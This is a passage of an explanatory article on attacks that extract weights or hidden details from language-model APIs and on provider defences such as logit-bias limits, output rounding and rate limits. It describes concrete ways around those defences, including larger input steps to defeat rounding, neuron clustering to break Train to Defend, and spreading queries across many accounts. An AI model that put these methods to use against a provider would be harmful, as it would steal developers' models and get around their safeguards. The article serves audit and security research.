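After the last-layer attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services along the lines that Carlini and colleagues had suggested. The researchers point out that most of these changes have drawbacks. Removing the option to bias chosen tokens takes away a way for customers to control a model's output, and adding noise to the logits makes the model less useful. A less disruptive option is to forbid customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack costs about ten times less with both. A provider can also disguise the model's width by adding artificial dimensions, which barely changes the answers. The researchers made a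 GPT-2 of width 768 look 1,024 wide.

Hiding log-probabilities altogether does not stop the attack if customers can still set logit biases. Suppose a model's reply begins with "nest". A customer can raise the bias on "teapot" until the reply begins with "teapot", and the smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

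Providers have nevertheless returned less information over time. In 2023 OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for text the customer supplies and kept only those for text the model generates. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI later cut the number of alternatives shown for each token from 20 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini returned log-probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but not from 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Security may be only one reason.

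This loss matters little for some purposes. The same paper found that asking newer GPT models to state their confidence in words works better for grading summaries than a standard method based on log-probabilities. But a membership test can't use stated confidence instead, because it needs the probability of the exact text.

Rounding the outputs is a milder restriction that at first seems to stop weight recovery completely. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a network's outputs to steps of about 0.0000000005, which changed them by about one part in ten billion. The 2020 attack, which had succeeded in 8 of 9 trials, then failed in all 9.

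The old attack moves the input by tiny amounts, so rounding hides the resulting change in the output. Larger moves avoid this. Suppose the output rises by 0.237 per unit of input and the service rounds to steps of 0.01. Moving the input by 0.001 usually produces no visible change. Moving it by 2 raises the rounded output by 47 or 48 steps, which gives an estimated slope of 0.235 or 0.24. This works as long as no neuron switches on or off along the way.

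With this change, Noman and colleagues recovered usable copies in all six trials at the original rounding and in five of six with steps of about 0.000008. They succeeded only once with steps of about 0.00003, so coarser rounding still helped, even though it changed the outputs by only five parts in a million. But these networks had one hidden layer and under 1,000 weights. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the attack worked even with steps of 0.008, so the safe level of rounding is uncertain.

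*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for the smooth neurons that language models use. With outputs rounded to four decimals, the attack's score for recovering weight directions rose from 0.33 with input steps of 0.01 to 0.92 with steps of 0.30. The paper does not claim that rounding can never work. However, label-only attacks have recovered the weights of small networks, even though returning only a label is the most extreme form of rounding.

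A defence built into the weights would be better for auditors, since the service could still return everything it returned before. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed the first such defence against weight recovery. Their method trains pairs of neurons to have similar weights, so they tend to switch on and off together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They reported that existing attacks had not succeeded after 48 hours.

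In autumn 2026 *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* showed that similar neurons often still switch at different places. The old attack had failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed, so it could confuse the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) with (1, 2, 3, 9). Comparing all the weights and the bias together raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% on six small digit-recognition networks.

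Providers can also hide a model's reasoning, though the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows that determined copiers may look for a way around this. When the reasoning is hidden, outside auditors cannot use it to learn why a model gave an answer, and third parties cannot use it to check whether another model learned from it.

### Limits on use

Rate limits are a more promising defence against weight recovery than against copying. On a network with about 3,300 weights, the attack by Noman and colleagues needed between 8 and 48 million queries, which a provider could easily notice. But someone copying a model by distillation sends ordinary questions and can spread them over thousands of accounts.

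Carlini and colleagues found several drawbacks to limiting the number of biased queries per prompt. The limit can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The provider must also record every customer's queries. To catch someone with many accounts, it must pool those records, which creates a privacy risk. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries has often been easy to evade.

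Large audits, such as the training-order test or the New York publishers' search for their articles, can look just like attacks. Smaller audits are less likely to run into limits. *KBF* (2026) checks whether a service is running the expected model by asking a few ordinary factual questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for changes in a model through the log-probabilities of a single output token, but only 23% of the reachable services on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them.

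Some obstacles to audits may be unrelated to security. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a provider that refused to turn off randomness in its model's answers, and others that didn't reveal their rate limits. In four cases, a service didn't handle a setting as documented.

### What auditors lose

Most of the useful queries that are at risk depend on the probability of text that the tester chooses:

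| Purpose | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a model trained on a benchmark | Log-probabilities for the questions in different orders |
| Ranking a newspaper's hidden string against unused ones | Log-probabilities for every string |
| Measuring how easily a model will output a book | Log-probabilities for the book's text |
| Tracing a model through its training order | Log-probabilities for training passages, or many sampled answers |
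| Eliciting leaked post-training data | Control over the markers that separate user and assistant |

A service that returns log-probabilities only for generated text therefore blocks several of these tests. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes an audit that needed the probabilities of actions the auditors specified, which closed services did not provide. The auditors instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether each action was justified and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which they considered a weaker test. The other closed services they tried returned no usable log-probabilities.

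Even a public interface with few restrictions may not be enough for a thorough audit. Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who have the weights can mount stronger attacks, study how the model works internally and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

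Developers can legitimately refuse the public such access, because it would also help people copy the model. Casper and his co-authors therefore propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for auditors, such as secure sites and confidentiality agreements. These safeguards would largely resolve the conflict between defence and auditing for auditors whom the developer accepts, because the public interface could stay restricted.

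Terms of service may also forbid tests by researchers who lack the developer's approval. Shayne Longpre and co-authors, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. They consider companies' own researcher programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part. A safe harbour would protect a researcher who sends many unusual prompts, but it would not restore log-probabilities that the service no longer returns.

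A newspaper in a dispute with a developer can't expect voluntary access, but a court can order it. In the New York case, the publishers' experts were able to query models that OpenAI had not released to the public.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check privacy claims without querying the model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes running differentially private training with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, so that others can verify how the developer trained the model. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, private training at ε = 2 lowered the AUC of a membership attack from 0.62 to 0.51. Such a certificate could reassure a patient that the developer had limited the influence of each record, but a newspaper could not use it to find out whether its articles were in the training data.
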